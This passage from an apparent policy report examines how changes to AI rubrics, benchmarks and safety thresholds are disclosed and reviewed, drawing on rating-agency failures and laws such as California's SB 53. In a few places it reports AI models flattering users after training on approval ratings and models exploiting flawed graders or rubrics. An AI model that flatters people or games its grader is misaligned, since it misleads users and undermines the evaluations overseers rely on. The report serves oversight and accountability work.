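*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) tested a much cruder edit, negating the criteria. Training on the negated rubric cut a model's score on 500 medical conversations from 23.4 to 4.3, while its score on a multiple-choice medical exam fell only from 61.8 to 61.2. The model kept its medical knowledge but behaved terribly with patients. A developer that checked only the exam would have missed this, much as OpenAI's standard evaluations missed the flattery.

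Some systems now revise their rubrics while the model is training. In *MetaRubric* (2026), between 30% and 61% of the criteria changed at least once, depending on the data. Training a model from the beginning on the final rubric alone raised its score on a set of hard medical questions from 8.83 to 9.04, while training with the full sequence of edits raised it to 13.02. The final rubric alone therefore produced 5% of the improvement on these questions and 21% on another benchmark. Someone who obtained a developer's current rubric could still fall far short of reproducing its model's performance.

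Fast edits can still be documented. *AMARIS* (2026), another system that edits rubrics during training, records each change and what the model should learn from it. It also has some criteria that the editor can't change. In the template, these include a two-point deduction for sycophancy, the sort of safeguard that a new approval signal could otherwise outweigh. But even a fixed deduction can lose influence if the editor keeps adding points elsewhere.

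None of these experiments edited a whole behaviour specification, and they used far smaller models than the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude. The experiments are good evidence that seemingly small edits can have large effects, but they don't show how large the effects would be at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### When the same criteria train and test a model

Developers want to test whether a model does what they trained it to do, so they use much the same criteria for training and testing. If those criteria contain a mistake, the model learns the mistake in training and then scores well on the test for repeating it.

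The business plan example shows how a change in criteria can go unnoticed. Suppose the old model, trained with a high weight on accuracy, gives the blunt answer, and the new model, trained with a high weight on approval, gives the flattering one.

| | Scored with old weights | Scored with new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| New model | 0.67 | 0.81 |

If the company scores each model with the weights it was trained on, the score falls only from 0.82 to 0.81, so little seems to have changed. If it scores both models with the new weights, the new model looks much better. Only scoring both with the old weights shows what was lost. Dual scoring would give all four scores, but each model has an advantage under the weights it was trained on, so the company would still need other evidence to decide which model is better.

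In April 2025, OpenAI evaluated a model with A/B tests that looked at users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. It had just added those ratings to the training reward, so good results were partly a sign that the model had learned to win approval, which isn't the same as having improved.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the company's tests of its specification, which use 596 prompts, each with a short public rubric. GPT-5 Thinking grades the answers with the Model Spec in its instructions. It scores each answer five times from 1 to 7, and an answer counts as compliant if its median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts. GPT-5 Thinking, which was also the grader, complied on 89%, the highest result of the six models reported.

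Part of that gap reflects changes in the Spec, as Guo and Wolfe acknowledge, because OpenAI trained the older models before it wrote some of the rules. Scoring every model against an older version of the Spec as well would help to show how much. The top-scoring model, GPT-5 Thinking, was also the grader. A model that misreads a rule may well break it and then mark its own answer as compliant. This doesn't prove that GPT-5 Thinking favoured its own answers, and the researchers did check the rubrics against human judgements of sample responses, but a grader from another company would be a useful check.

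Some evidence suggests that the choice of judge matters. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell according to both judges' scores, but it fell less with a judge from the training grader's model family than with an outside judge. To detect this kind of problem during training, *Rubric Dropout* scores the same answers every 20 steps with both the training grader and a stronger model from a different family. If the training grader's scores rise while the other's fall, the model being trained is probably learning to exploit its grader. A grader that is always a bit too generous wouldn't produce that pattern, since its scores would be too high from the start.

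Separate tests can also lose their independence over time. OpenAI now uses sycophancy evaluations when deciding whether to release a model. If a developer trains ten candidates and releases the one that scores best on such a test, it also selects for the test's mistakes, even if the reward never included the test's scores.

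## What do AI laws and standards already require when criteria change?

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish material changes to their safety frameworks and give reasons for them. New York and Illinois have passed laws with almost the same requirement, and most of the big American developers have accepted a similar one in the European Union. These rules cover capability thresholds but largely leave out benchmarks, rubrics and behaviour specifications.

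### California's SB 53

California's law, usually called SB 53, places its main duties on large frontier developers. These companies have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires each of them to write, follow and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose such a risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

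The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.

Suppose a developer's threshold is AI that doubles its researchers' productivity. On 1 March, the developer changes the threshold to AI that doubles the overall pace of progress, which is harder to reach. On 5 March, it releases a model that crosses the old threshold but not the new one, and on 30 March it publishes the revised framework. The developer has met the deadline, but for more than three weeks after the release, the public could see only the old threshold. An EU rating agency would have had to publish the proposed change and wait a month for comments before making it.

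Two other duties limit the damage. By 5 March the developer must publish a transparency report on the model summarizing its risk assessments and their results, so a careful reader might notice the new threshold. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework. The developer would probably break that ban if it announced on 5 March that the model was below its published threshold.

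The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that finds a bug in an old risk test therefore doesn't have to announce it, whereas a rating agency would have to announce a significant error. But repeating the old result after finding the bug would be hard to defend.

Section 22757.12 doesn't define "material", so the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material. A developer that considers an edit insignificant, as Anthropic considered its April 2026 threshold clarification, could conclude that it doesn't have to justify the edit. A developer may also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed, explain why, and keep the full text for five years.

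The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large and 0.002% for a company with $50 billion in revenue, so the law relies much more on embarrassment than on fines.

### Which document the law covers

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. Its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond the law or differ from it.

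Anthropic changed its voluntary policy when it dropped the implied promise to pause in February 2026. The 30-day duty would apply only if the change also altered the compliance framework, or if a court decided that the voluntary policy was part of that framework. The two documents differ, since the compliance framework, when first published, covered the nuclear, radiological and cyber risks that version 3.0 of the voluntary policy dropped. The ban on misleading statements about risk management would probably apply to both documents.

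A good argument for having two documents is that a company will write down fewer goals if it can be fined for missing any of them. But the most closely watched policy in the industry may then be one that the company can change without being legally required to explain why.

Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it would stop developers from abandoning their commitments "quietly". The law does this for commitments in the framework it requires, but a developer can still abandon them openly, much as a rating agency can openly adopt a weak methodology.

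Whether the 30-day duty applies also depends on how detailed the framework is. Changing a test or pass mark changes the framework only if the framework specifies it. If the framework requires only "appropriate tests", the developer can replace a hard test with an easy one without changing the framework. A developer that wants to avoid publishing justifications therefore has a reason to be vague. ESMA's guidance for rating agencies is better on this point because a change can be material simply by affecting a significant number of ratings.

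### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended text, copies California's yearly review, 30-day deadline and ban on misleading statements almost word for word. A developer that violates the act, including by failing to comply with its own framework, can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

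New York's law differs from California's mainly in giving a new office the power to write rules. The office is part of the state's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could probably use this power to make developers estimate the effect of a new threshold, without a new statute. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office had opened registration for developers by mid-November, and that the attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the law. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed second version of the act would add independent audits by state-licensed auditors.

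Illinois has already passed an audit requirement. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers there must publish frameworks from January 2028, with the same 30-day duty for changes. Developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the act, assess their internal controls and explain each deviation. They then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

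This audit should be good at finding unpublished departures, such as running different tests from the ones in the developer's framework. An auditor with access to the developer's records would not need the luck that exposed S&P's unpublished averages. But the audit covers compliance with the act, so the auditor wouldn't have to decide whether a properly published new threshold was worse than the old one.

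The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as an issuer chooses and pays a rating agency. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, barred either party from having a financial interest in the other and barred any payment that depended on the result. These conditions are sensible, but they would not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor the following year.

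### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". These companies can show that they comply through the voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) from the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In the code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories commit to adopting, following and updating a state-of-the-art framework, and to notifying the AI Office.

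Signatories to the EU's GPAI Code must update their framework every year or whenever material changes occur, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI code*. Measure 1.3 of the chapter requires each update to include a changelog with a version number, the date, and an explanation of how and why the framework changed. Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office access to the unredacted framework and its updates within five business days of the signatory confirming them. METR's (2025) model framework for the Code has separate sections for the changelog and for the events that should trigger a reassessment.

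The AI Office therefore learns of a change sooner than Californians do, and sees more of it. The European public may see less than Californians do, because signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only "as necessary".

The Code gives regulators some say over the content of the criteria, unlike the EU's rules on rating agencies. Signatories still choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they have committed to keeping the framework state of the art and the risks acceptable. The AI Office could reasonably object that a new threshold fails that standard, even if the company announced it on time and explained it well. How much influence this gives regulators will depend largely on how confident the AI Office is in disputing a company's technical judgement.

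Each signatory must also keep its Model Report up to date. The company gives the AI Office this report on how it assessed the model's risks before placing the model on the market. The duty to update it could require a company to reassess an older model after changing a threshold, though the commitment doesn't mention that case.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) reports that the company cited concerns about innovation in Europe. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, but it may demonstrate compliance in other ways and has not committed to keeping a changelog under the Code.

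The AI Act's rules for these models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could request information, seek access to models or order recalls. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million in California.

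### What Congress might change

Congress had not passed a law overriding the state duties by early December 2026, but several drafts would affect them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. If Congress blocked the state laws without setting its own rule on framework changes, American developers could have no legal duty to explain a new threshold.

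In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed another federal law, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. The law would regulate his own company. It would also make changes to criteria matter more, because a developer that eased its own threshold might escape a government block as well as a voluntary commitment.

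A legislature could avoid this problem by writing the threshold into the statute, where a developer couldn't edit it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier draft bill from Anthropic that did something similar. Under that bill, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But somebody would still have to choose the tests used to decide whether a model poses such a risk, and a lenient test can have the same effect as a high threshold.

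### Rules for the evaluators

AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. These conditions matter when criteria change because an evaluator who needs the developer's permission to publish may be unable to report that the developer changed a threshold. They give less guidance on what an evaluator should tell its readers when it revises its own tests.

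States have meanwhile started to license or register evaluators, often under the name of independent verification organisations. Kalkar and colleagues list the laws and bills as of October 2026:

- California passed SB 813 in September, which lets an organisation earn an official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers don't have to use one. A companion law requires AI auditors to register by 2029.
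- Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five organisations, which assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state.
- Virginia has commissioned a study of whether such organisations would be useful.
- An Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence that the state could revoke if the organisation's methods became obsolete.
- The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an organisation with a federal licence.

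Ohio's bill is the only one on this list with a stated penalty for letting methods go out of date. The threat of losing a licence might have given S&P a reason to release its stricter CDO model sooner, although a regulator would first have had to discover that the old model was out of date.

A company that passes Connecticut's assessment can use the result as evidence to defend itself in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to want a pass whether or not they deserve it, as capital rules did with AAA ratings. Because the state sets the standards, evaluators have less room to compete by being lenient, but they still have to interpret those standards.

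### Where the gaps are

This table compares the AI rules with the rules for rating agencies. A dash means the regime has no specific requirement for that element when criteria change.

| Element | Rating agencies | California and New York | Illinois, from 2028 | EU Code | Benchmarks and training criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | One month in the EU; optional in the US | — | — | — | — |
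| Stated reason | Required | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | In the changelog | — |
| Expected effect on results | Required | — | — | — | — |
| Version used | Required for each rating in the US | — | — | Version number on the framework | — |
| Independent review | Required in the EU, with exemptions; optional in the US | — | Yearly audit of compliance | — | — |
| Board approval | Required in the US | — | — | — | — |
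| Treatment of earlier results | Six-month review in the EU; "reasonable period" in the US | — | — | Model Reports kept up to date | — |
| Error notices | Required if significant | — | Auditor explains deviations | — | — |

The gap in the row on expected effects is probably the most serious one in the rules on thresholds. A developer can give a good reason for a new threshold without mentioning that its latest model would have crossed the old one. In the March example, an outsider would want to know that fact most.

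Some of the gaps can be defended. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that the law should start with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Requiring a month's consultation on every threshold change could delay an urgent tightening, and some companies already do more than the law requires. For example, Anthropic's board approves changes to its voluntary policy. But lawmakers could require developers to estimate the effect of a change without having to predict the technology themselves, since developers already have their old test results.

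These laws mostly don't cover benchmarks because the organizations that run them, such as METR and LMArena, don't train frontier models. Those organizations therefore have no duty to explain a new task set or announce that they have removed a model. A developer's use of a benchmark could bring it within the law, but only if the developer's framework names the benchmark or depends on it closely enough for a revision to count as a material modification. None of these laws specifically requires a correction when many of a benchmark's tasks turn out to be broken, as in SWE-bench Verified, even if a developer relies on the benchmark to decide on safeguards.

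Training criteria are covered even less. Suppose SB 53 had been in force in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made its model flatter users, and that the model was large enough for the law to cover. If OpenAI had judged the new version "substantially modified", it would have had to publish a transparency report giving the model's languages, intended uses and catastrophic risk assessments. It would not have had to mention the new reward for users' thumbs-up ratings, because flattery doesn't normally threaten 50 lives or $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

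The main exception is training that serves as a safeguard. For example, a developer might reward a model for refusing to help with biological weapons. Its framework must describe how it applies such protections, so if the developer later reduced that reward, it might have to publish the change and a justification. But if the framework said only that the company trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, that would still be true after the reduction, and the developer could argue that it had modified nothing.

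## What should be disclosed when an AI criterion changes?

Anyone who changes an AI criterion should publish a change record, a short account of what changed, why, and how the change affects results. The rating agencies' failures suggest nine items to include. The most important is the expected effect on scores and decisions, which the AI laws passed so far don't require anyone to disclose. Developers can nearly always publish this effect, even when they have good reasons to keep other parts of the record private. Some tests contain dangerous knowledge, and most lose their value once models have trained on them.

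### Nine items for a change record

Suppose a developer tests its models on 500 coding tasks, and its safety framework requires extra security for any model that passes at least 70% of them. Model A is already on sale and Model B is nearly ready. The developer then finds faults in 100 of the tasks and removes them. Its change record could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old and new text | 500 tasks before, 400 after, with the numbers of the removed tasks |
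| Dates | First fault report 3 March; decision 20 May; in effect 1 June |
| Reason | Automated tests in the removed tasks reject correct solutions |
| People | The evaluation team proposed the change and the head of safety approved it |
| Results known at the time | Both models' scores on all 500 tasks |
| Systems affected | A and B, with exact version numbers |
| Expected effect | A rises from 60% to 68% and B from 65% to 75%, which takes B over the threshold |
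| Version | 2.0; older scores keep the label 1.0 |
| Errors found | 100 faulty tasks, which probably made earlier scores too low |

The record needs the full text of both the old and new criteria, because investors who used Moody's CDO ratings could read the old Aaa limit but not the looser one that analysts were using. A list of edits is a poor substitute, since the developer decides what goes on it. OpenAI's list for its 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, left out a change to its testing commitments. Publishing both versions of a policy is easy, but publishing both versions of a test may reveal the questions. The old version also has to stay available. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, keeps each release unchanged and makes corrections in a new release, which specifies the exact tasks, websites and software.

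The record of a change should include the dates when someone first noticed the problem, when the developer decided to act and when the change took effect. A single date would not have exposed S&P's delay in releasing its stricter CDO model. These dates are easy to record, but they can be embarrassing and may help someone who later sues the developer for waiting.

A useful reason for a change implies a prediction that others can check. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) gives the example of a revision meant to make categories clearer. If the reason is right, human labellers' rate of agreement should change measurably. In the coding example, programmers could write correct solutions to some of the removed tasks and see whether the tests reject them. Someone has to run these checks, and a checkable reason can still be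 incomplete. S&P explained its 20% target for commercial mortgages without mentioning its analyst's estimate of 29.5%.

A record of who proposed and approved a change would prevent disputes like the one over whether anyone senior at S&P had approved Barbara Duka's new method. But publishing names could expose staff to abuse and discourage them from proposing unpopular corrections, so the public version of the record should give only their roles, and the developer should keep the names on file.

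Developers will probably resist listing the results they had already seen when they changed a criterion. The list matters because an evaluator often has several reasonable methods to choose from. METR found that alternative ways of fitting its curves lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35%. Using only its private tasks cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about twelve hours to about seven. METR published these alternatives, but an evaluator that compared them privately and published only one could have chosen the result it preferred without making a technical mistake. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that evaluators record their plan before testing, then document and justify any later changes. Changing a criterion after seeing results doesn't prove bad faith, since people often discover faulty tasks by investigating surprising scores. The list may reveal an unreleased model,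 in which case the developer could delay publishing the list until the model launches.

When S&P changed its commercial mortgage criteria in 2009, it identified every affected tranche. AI developers would find this harder because the same name can refer to different models over time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers that sell access to their models. The name "deepseek-chat" had pointed to ten successive releases in nineteen months. Only Anthropic named the exact version behind a safety evaluation, and it did not do so for every result. None of the developers gave outsiders a way to confirm that they were using the evaluated model. A list of affected systems therefore needs to give exact versions, and the developer needs to keep organized records of its old results.

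Each score also needs a label giving the version of the test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI about a set of very hard mathematics problems, notes that OpenAI's own scores differed from Epoch's. OpenAI may have used better tools or more computing power, or a different version of the test, since one had 180 problems and another had 290. Such differences are common. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results and found that scores diverged by more than 5% in 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported on the same measure. It also found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. A version label takes little effort to add, but it won't reveal whether graders used discretion within a version, as Morningstar's analysts did.

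Errors should go into the record before the corrected results are ready. Moody's knew about its CPDO coding error for more than a year before a newspaper exposed it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page is a much better model. On 11 May 2026 it carried a warning that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The early estimate was too low, but readers knew to be careful with the scores in the meantime. The drawback of early notices is that some will be false alarms.

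### How much of the gain comes from the model?

In the coding example, the developer might advertise B's 75% on the new test as an improvement on A's 60% on the old one. Both numbers are correct, but the comparison is misleading.

| | Old test (500 tasks) | New test (400 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 300 passed, 60% | 272 passed, 68% |
| Model B | 325 passed, 65% | 300 passed, 75% |

The advertised rise is 15 points. If we change the model first and then the test, it splits like this:

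(65 − 60) + (75 − 65) = 5 points from the model + 10 from the criteria

If we change the test first and then the model, the split is different:

(75 − 68) + (68 − 60) = 7 points from the model + 8 from the criteria

Neither order is more correct. The two orders give different results because removing the tasks raised B's score by 10 points and A's by only 8. A developer could report the average, which attributes 6 points to the model and 9 to the criteria, but one that was free to choose would probably advertise the 7-point gain for the model. It should therefore publish all four scores, those of both models with and without the removed tasks.

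Readers can also work out from the four scores that A passed 28 of the removed tasks and B passed 25. This is slightly odd, because B is the stronger model on the remaining tasks. Faulty tests or chance could explain it, but a developer might also have removed tasks because its new model failed them. The choice of tasks could greatly affect B's score, which would range from 56% (225 out of 400) if the developer removed 100 tasks that B had passed to 81% (325 out of 400) if it removed 100 that B had failed.

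B scores below the 70% security threshold on the old test and above it on the new one, so the developer must add security even though B hasn't changed. That may be warranted, because the faulty tasks may have hidden some of B's ability. If the scores were reversed, the same kind of correction would remove the security requirement just before a launch. The developer might also raise the threshold to 80%, arguing that it chose 70% for a test with 100 faulty tasks. This argument could be fair, but the higher threshold would exempt B again, so raising it needs its own change record.

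METR's data contain an example of why the order matters. When METR revised its time horizon measure, it changed both the tasks and the software that runs the agents, and it tested OpenAI's o3 model with all four combinations of the old and new versions.

| o3's 50% time horizon | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

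The total rise is 25 minutes. If the software changes first, it lowers the estimate by 16 minutes and the new tasks then raise it by 41. If the tasks change first, they add 22 minutes and the software adds 3. So whether the software raises or lowers the estimate depends on the order. Some of this is chance, since METR's range for the 78-minute estimate runs from 39 to 150 minutes, but a developer that published only one order could choose which effect to report.

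The cost of dual scoring depends on the change. If tasks are removed, the developer only has to recalculate the old scores without them, provided it has kept the result for each task. If the grader changes, the developer has to regrade the stored answers. New tasks are the most expensive because old models have to attempt them, and some of those models may no longer be available. Evaluators can save money by focusing on the models most likely to be affected. When Epoch corrected the wording of one FrontierMath problem, it gave the new version only to models that had scored above 10% on the problem's tier.

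### Which changes are material?

Correcting a spelling mistake shouldn't require disclosing nine items. Many benchmark maintainers already sort their edits, usually by type. *EvEMTBench* (2026), a benchmark for protecting power grids, needs a new version when its labels or metrics change, but not necessarily when someone adds an optional test. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) records clarifications of its documentation in a changelog and creates a new release for material changes to the data. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) describes a system with major, minor and patch versions, in which a patch fixes a bug or updates the documentation.

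Sorting changes by type works badly for bug fixes, because a bug fix can change results a lot. METR's correction to its curve fitting lowered some time horizons by up to 20%. Epoch moved FrontierMath from version 1.1.2 to 1.1.3 for a routine software upgrade, and the next day from 1.1.3 to 1.1.4 for corrections that changed the scores of leading models. That set has 48 problems, so each is worth about two percentage points. Readers could not tell from the version numbers which update had changed the scores.

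A better rule would look at effects as well. I would call a change material if it meets any of these tests:

 

- At least one system ends up on a different side of a threshold.
- A published score moves by more than a limit set in advance, counting all the edits since the last full record.
- Informed readers of the old and new wording would decide a realistic case differently.
- The change affects what a model earns reward for in training.

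Raising a threshold from 70% to 80% is material under the threshold test, even though no score changes. A spelling correction usually meets none of the four tests, but it can meet one. Epoch found a mistake in the wording of one public FrontierMath problem, and several models turned out to have correctly answered the problem as written.

Reuel and colleagues flag score differences above 5%, whatever the size of the test. For criteria changes, a limit of two points would often be better. A score of 65% on 500 tasks has a margin of error of about four points either way, so a two-point gap between two models could easily be due to chance. But if a developer marks the same stored answers under new criteria and the score moves by two points, the new criteria caused the change. The effects of successive edits need to be added up, because five changes of one point each would otherwise stay under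 the limit.

The wording test is for policies, which may have no score to compare. A developer could describe ten imaginary models to a few outsiders and ask which ones cross the old threshold and which cross the new one. Anthropic's clarification that "progress" meant overall AI progress, not researchers' productivity, would probably have been material under this test.

Readers won't always agree on what a document discloses. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) reports that two outsiders judged what 41 documents disclosed about their evaluations. Their median agreement across the questions was 0.21, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, mostly because they disagreed about when a question applied. If readers disagree about whether an edit has moved a threshold, the developer should treat the edit as material, because the public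 will be confused too.

Training changes need a low limit because a model can learn to exploit even a small mistake in a rubric or grader.

Some material changes need a fuller response than others. Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar approach for updates to models already in use, in which a jump in capability triggers a full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour triggers an update to the documentation, and a new component, such as a filter, triggers a notice. They warn that companies could learn to keep their models steady on the reference tests while letting them drift elsewhere. Developers could exploit a fixed limit on score changes in the same way, so whoever checks the records should occasionally review edits that a developer has called immaterial.

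### Tests that have to stay secret

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of AI benchmarks, recommends withholding some questions because models may train on published ones even when nobody intends to cheat. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) lists several degrees of secrecy: fully public tests, public questions without answers, tests that only researchers can see, closed tests, and tests whose questions keep changing.

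*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, keeps its live questions private but publishes its method, its results and sample questions that it has never used for scoring. Maintainers who change a test with private questions can similarly publish how many questions they removed from each category, how each model had done on those questions, and how well the questions separated strong models from weak ones. If strong models tend to fail a question that weak models pass, the question is probably faulty, and maintainers can report this pattern without revealing the question's text.

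Somebody independent should be able to read the sealed questions, because statistics alone may not explain a pattern in the results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) analysed 1,000 questions from an old test of simple deduction, such as working out which animal a wolf called Emily is afraid of. The questions formed three clusters that largely matched the correct answer: wolves in one, sheep in another, and mice and cats in the third. Models may have been relying partly on associations about which animals are frightening. The statistics revealed the clusters, but the researchers had to look at the answers to interpret the clusters.

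The record should also say who else can see the unpublished test problems, because a test kept secret from the public is less reliable than it appears if one of the companies being tested can see it. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI acknowledges that it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement and did not explain OpenAI's access when it first announced the partnership.

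Sealing a test also protects it only partially. Angulo and colleagues describe five ways answers can reach a model, and a private test set blocks only one, the direct leak of the questions. A model can still learn from the documents the questions came from, learn the outcome of an event that was undecided when the question was written, train on very similar questions, or find the answers during the test. Angulo and colleagues want each published score to come with a short form covering these and other conditions, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer. Change records should allow "unknown" too, because requiring a definite answer would encourage guessing.

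Delaying publication solves part of the problem. The developer in the coding example can publish its 100 removed tasks immediately, unless they closely resemble the 400 it still uses. It can publish the others later, but it needs to set a date, or the delay may become permanent.

### Dangerous tests and private graders

The questions and model answers in a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may be just as dangerous in five years, so delaying disclosure doesn't work. A record of exactly which requests a safeguard no longer catches could also help attackers. In these cases, the developer should file the full record confidentially with a regulator and publish a shorter one, which can still include the date, the general reason, the number of models affected, whether the criterion became stricter or looser, and whether any model crossed a threshold.

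Kalkar and colleagues suggest a similar division for outside evaluations, in which the company and an oversight body get the full findings and the public gets a statement of the scope, overall result and limitations. They add that confidentiality should not let a company suppress material findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* also accepts redacted public reports, provided that the company's board and sometimes regulators get the full ones. However, an understaffed regulator may never read a confidential filing, and the public can't tell whether it has. If the direction of the change is published, outsiders have at least one fact to ask about.

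Developers have a commercial reason to protect their graders and training rubrics, which are expensive to make and which competitors could copy. But a competitor gains little from learning that a developer replaced its grader on 1 June, that the new one agrees with human experts on 92% of answers instead of 83%, or how much two models' scores changed. The developer can publish those facts and keep the grader's instructions private. If a change makes a model more willing to flatter users, the developer should disclose that effect even if it keeps the exact reward weights secret.

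Releasing code isn't necessarily better disclosure, because outsiders can easily miss a change in it, as with the looser Aaa limit in Moody's rating software. If a developer explains a new grader to a big customer, or a benchmark maintainer explains one to a favoured developer, they should give the public the same explanation.

### Too many records to read

Some training systems edit their rubrics many times in a single run, so announcing each edit separately would be useless. Developers could log small edits automatically and publish them in batches, perhaps monthly or with each new model. They should disclose errors that affect current decisions, and changes that move a model across a threshold, without waiting for the next batch.

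When several criteria change at once, a change that raises a score by six points can hide one that lowers it by six. The OpenAI update that made ChatGPT flatter users combined several changes that had each looked good separately. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten changes have 1,024 possible combinations. A reasonable compromise is to score the old criteria, the full batch, and each material change on its own, which takes at most twelve rounds of scoring for ten changes.

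Evaluation Cards, the system that Reuel and colleagues built, shows a plain-language summary by default and technical details on request. Policy staff told the researchers that they had little time to dig through the details themselves. A change record could likewise start with one sentence, such as "Removing 100 faulty tasks raised Model B's score from 65% to 75% and moved it above our security threshold", and link to everything else.

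Long changelogs can still omit important changes. Eight of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied had a public changelog, but most entries covered new models and prices, and only two developers flagged changes relevant to safety.

Small evaluators may worry more about writing change records than about reading them. Reuel and colleagues found that the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for, so adding another long form is unlikely to help. Software can fill in much of a change record, including the version, the date, the affected systems and often the dual scores. MTEB, a benchmark for the models behind search tools, already generates its changelogs automatically. People would still have to write the reason for the change and list the results they had seen, but a paragraph would be enough for most changes.

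## Who should review and approve a change to AI criteria?

For most changes, a colleague who didn't propose them is a good enough reviewer. A change that loosens a safety threshold needs an outside evaluator the developer didn't choose. It also needs to be decided before anyone knows the results it will affect, because a reviewer who sees one reasonable proposal can't tell how many others the developer tried first.

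### Five possible reviewers

| Reviewer | What it can see | Who pays | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate internal team | Nearly everything | The developer | Managers overrule it |
| Board of directors | What managers show it | The developer | It approves what it doesn't understand |
| Outside evaluator | What the developer agrees to share | The developer, donors or a levy | It softens findings to keep its access |
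| Public body | Whatever the law lets it demand | Taxpayers or industry fees | It lacks staff, or looks for the wrong thing |
| Public comment | What the developer publishes | Commenters, with their own time | Interested companies write most of the comments |

An internal team can start reviewing a change the same day and read the messages in which colleagues argued for it. But the company can put pressure on the team's members because it employs them. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) say in *Outsider Oversight*, a comparison of audit systems in different industries, that Google dismissed AI researchers and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. Internal review can also fail without pressure from management. The S&P team checking the model for commercial mortgage-backed securities kept checking the old version after the rating group had changed it.

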